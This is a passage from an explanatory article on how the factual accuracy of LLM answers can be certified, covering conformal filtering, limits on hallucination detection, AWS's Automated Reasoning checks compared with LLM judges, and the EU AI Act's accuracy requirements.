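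Rehman and Yeh had only 60 questions in each set and used 30 of them to set the threshold. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores, so one confident falsehood can determine how much text the software deletes from every future answer. A larger set would make the threshold more stable. Each model family also labelled its own claims, and the labels recorded whether the retrieved documents supported the claims, not whether they were true.

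The guarantee fails when the new answers differ from the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the threshold using claims from GPT-4 and then filtered answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones that a model rated as claims it might have written, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding similar falsehoods to the labelled set restored the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. The method therefore handles confident falsehoods worst, because they score as highly as true claims and the software cannot remove them without removing the true claims too.

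### When detection is possible at all

Better scores would preserve more true claims. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) examine whether a perfect detector is possible even with unlimited time and computing power.

In one formal model of the problem, a "world" is a set of true statements. A detector has a list of possible worlds but doesn't know which one is real. It receives true statements from the real world one at a time, and it can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether the language model produces anything false.

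Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector trained only on true statements can succeed exactly when some method could identify the real world from the same statements. Results from the 1960s to the 1980s on identifying a language from examples show that such identification is impossible for most collections of worlds.

Suppose all possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every statement might be true, or only the first hundred, the first thousand, or any other number. A language model produces all of them. After the detector has seen statements 1 to 1,000, it can't tell whether statement 1,001 is false or just hasn't come up yet, and waiting for more true statements never settles the question. An airline's archive of correct replies has the same weakness. It contains no promise of a refund 90 days after the ticket's issue, but it also lacks many true statements, so the promise's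 absence doesn't show that it is false.

A detector can catch a language model's false statements if it eventually sees every statement labelled as true or false. It checks whether the model produces any statement labelled false, and reports a problem as soon as it finds one. This proof works for every collection of possible worlds that can be put in a numbered list. Llama Guard's training labels don't meet the proof's requirements because they mark policy violations rather than whether statements are true.

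Both halves of the theorem are weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The positive result guarantees success only "in the limit", with no figure for how many examples are needed, and assumes that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave wrong labels as an open question. The verdict also applies to the model as a whole, so a customer can't use it to check a single answer. A random sample of labelled answers is more useful for a certificate because it gives a bound on the error rate after a known amount of work. The negative result doesn't rule out detectors that are right most of the time, and it doesn't apply where the facts are already known, as when an airline has written down all its fare rules and can therefore identify false refund claims.

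### Rules, records and arithmetic

Complete written rules allow a stronger kind of check. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, another option in Bedrock Guardrails, use language models to turn a company's policy document into variables and logical rules, which its experts can review and test. When the assistant answers a question, three language models translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the tool accepts a translation only if all three agree on its meaning. A solver, a program that works out what logical formulas imply, then determines whether the rules prove the conclusion, contradict it or leave it open.

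An and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a park's admission fees. A ticket costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%, for a total of $35.75. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that they don't have enough. But visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of value, although using them limits the senior discount to 25%. With $15 of credits, the total comes to $35.34. The solver found this combination and rejected the chatbot's answer as unproven. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both accepted the answer.

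AWS advertised the tool in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) and still promised "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The paper supports a narrower claim. It reports "soundness" above 99%, defined as 100% minus the percentage of all decisions, including rejections, that were wrong approvals, so a tool that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%.

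The next table compares the tool with two LLM judges on a benchmark of 1,689 statements, 1,131 of which follow from the policy. The last column is the residual error rate, calculated from the published counts.

| Checker | Soundness | Valid statements approved | Wrong approvals | Errors among approved statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 99.4% | 169 (15%) | 10 | 5.6% |
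| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 317 (28%) | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.9% | 400 (35%) | 35 | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 622 (55%) | 49 | 7.3% |

Even with three translations, about one approval in 18 was wrong. That is a large improvement on the benchmark itself, where a third of the statements were invalid, but it is far from one in a hundred. The tool also approved only 15% of the valid statements. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which a buyer would naturally take to mean that the tool recognises nearly all correct answers. AWS may have measured this on simpler policies than this benchmark's.

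A solver's proof is reliable, so the wrong approvals most likely come from the translations or the benchmark's labels. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals by almost half. A mistake in the policy model would affect every answer that relies on the faulty rule, which is why the experts' review matters. If the airline gives the tool last year's fare rules, the solver will approve answers that match those rules even if they are now out of date.

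Database lookups give similar assurance for single facts. If a customer asks whether the airline has paid a refund, software can fetch the payment record and insert the date into a fixed sentence, so the language model never writes the date. The model only has to identify the right customer and question. It can also pass arithmetic to a calculator. If it enters Jake Moffatt's two fares, $794.98 and $845.38, the total of $1,640.36 will be right as long as it picked the right fares.

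These designs make certification less work because they reduce the number of things that can go wrong. An airline that answers refund questions with 200 approved paragraphs can have a lawyer read all 200 instead of estimating how many are false. The airline then needs a sample only to measure how often the assistant picks the wrong paragraph. However, the assistant can answer fewer questions, and customers whose questions fit none of the paragraphs have to wait for a member of staff.

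### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires accuracy only of "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. An airline's refund assistant would probably fall outside both groups, so the airline would be left with general duties, such as the reasonable care that the tribunal expected of Air Canada.

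Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Article 15*, sets no minimum level of accuracy. The table compares these requirements with the five parts of a certificate.

| Part of the certificate | EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Population of questions | No sampling rule, but the European Commission's *Recital 74* ties accuracy to the system's intended purpose |
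| Definition of an error | The provider must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use |
| Bound | The provider must declare the level of accuracy, which must be "appropriate" |
| Confidence level | No requirement |
| Period and version | Consistent performance throughout the lifecycle |

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

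Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, so later standards may fill in the missing parts. As the text stands, a provider could apparently meet the duty to declare a metric by publishing an F1 score from a public benchmark. A buyer couldn't tell from that score how many of the answers its own customers receive would be false.
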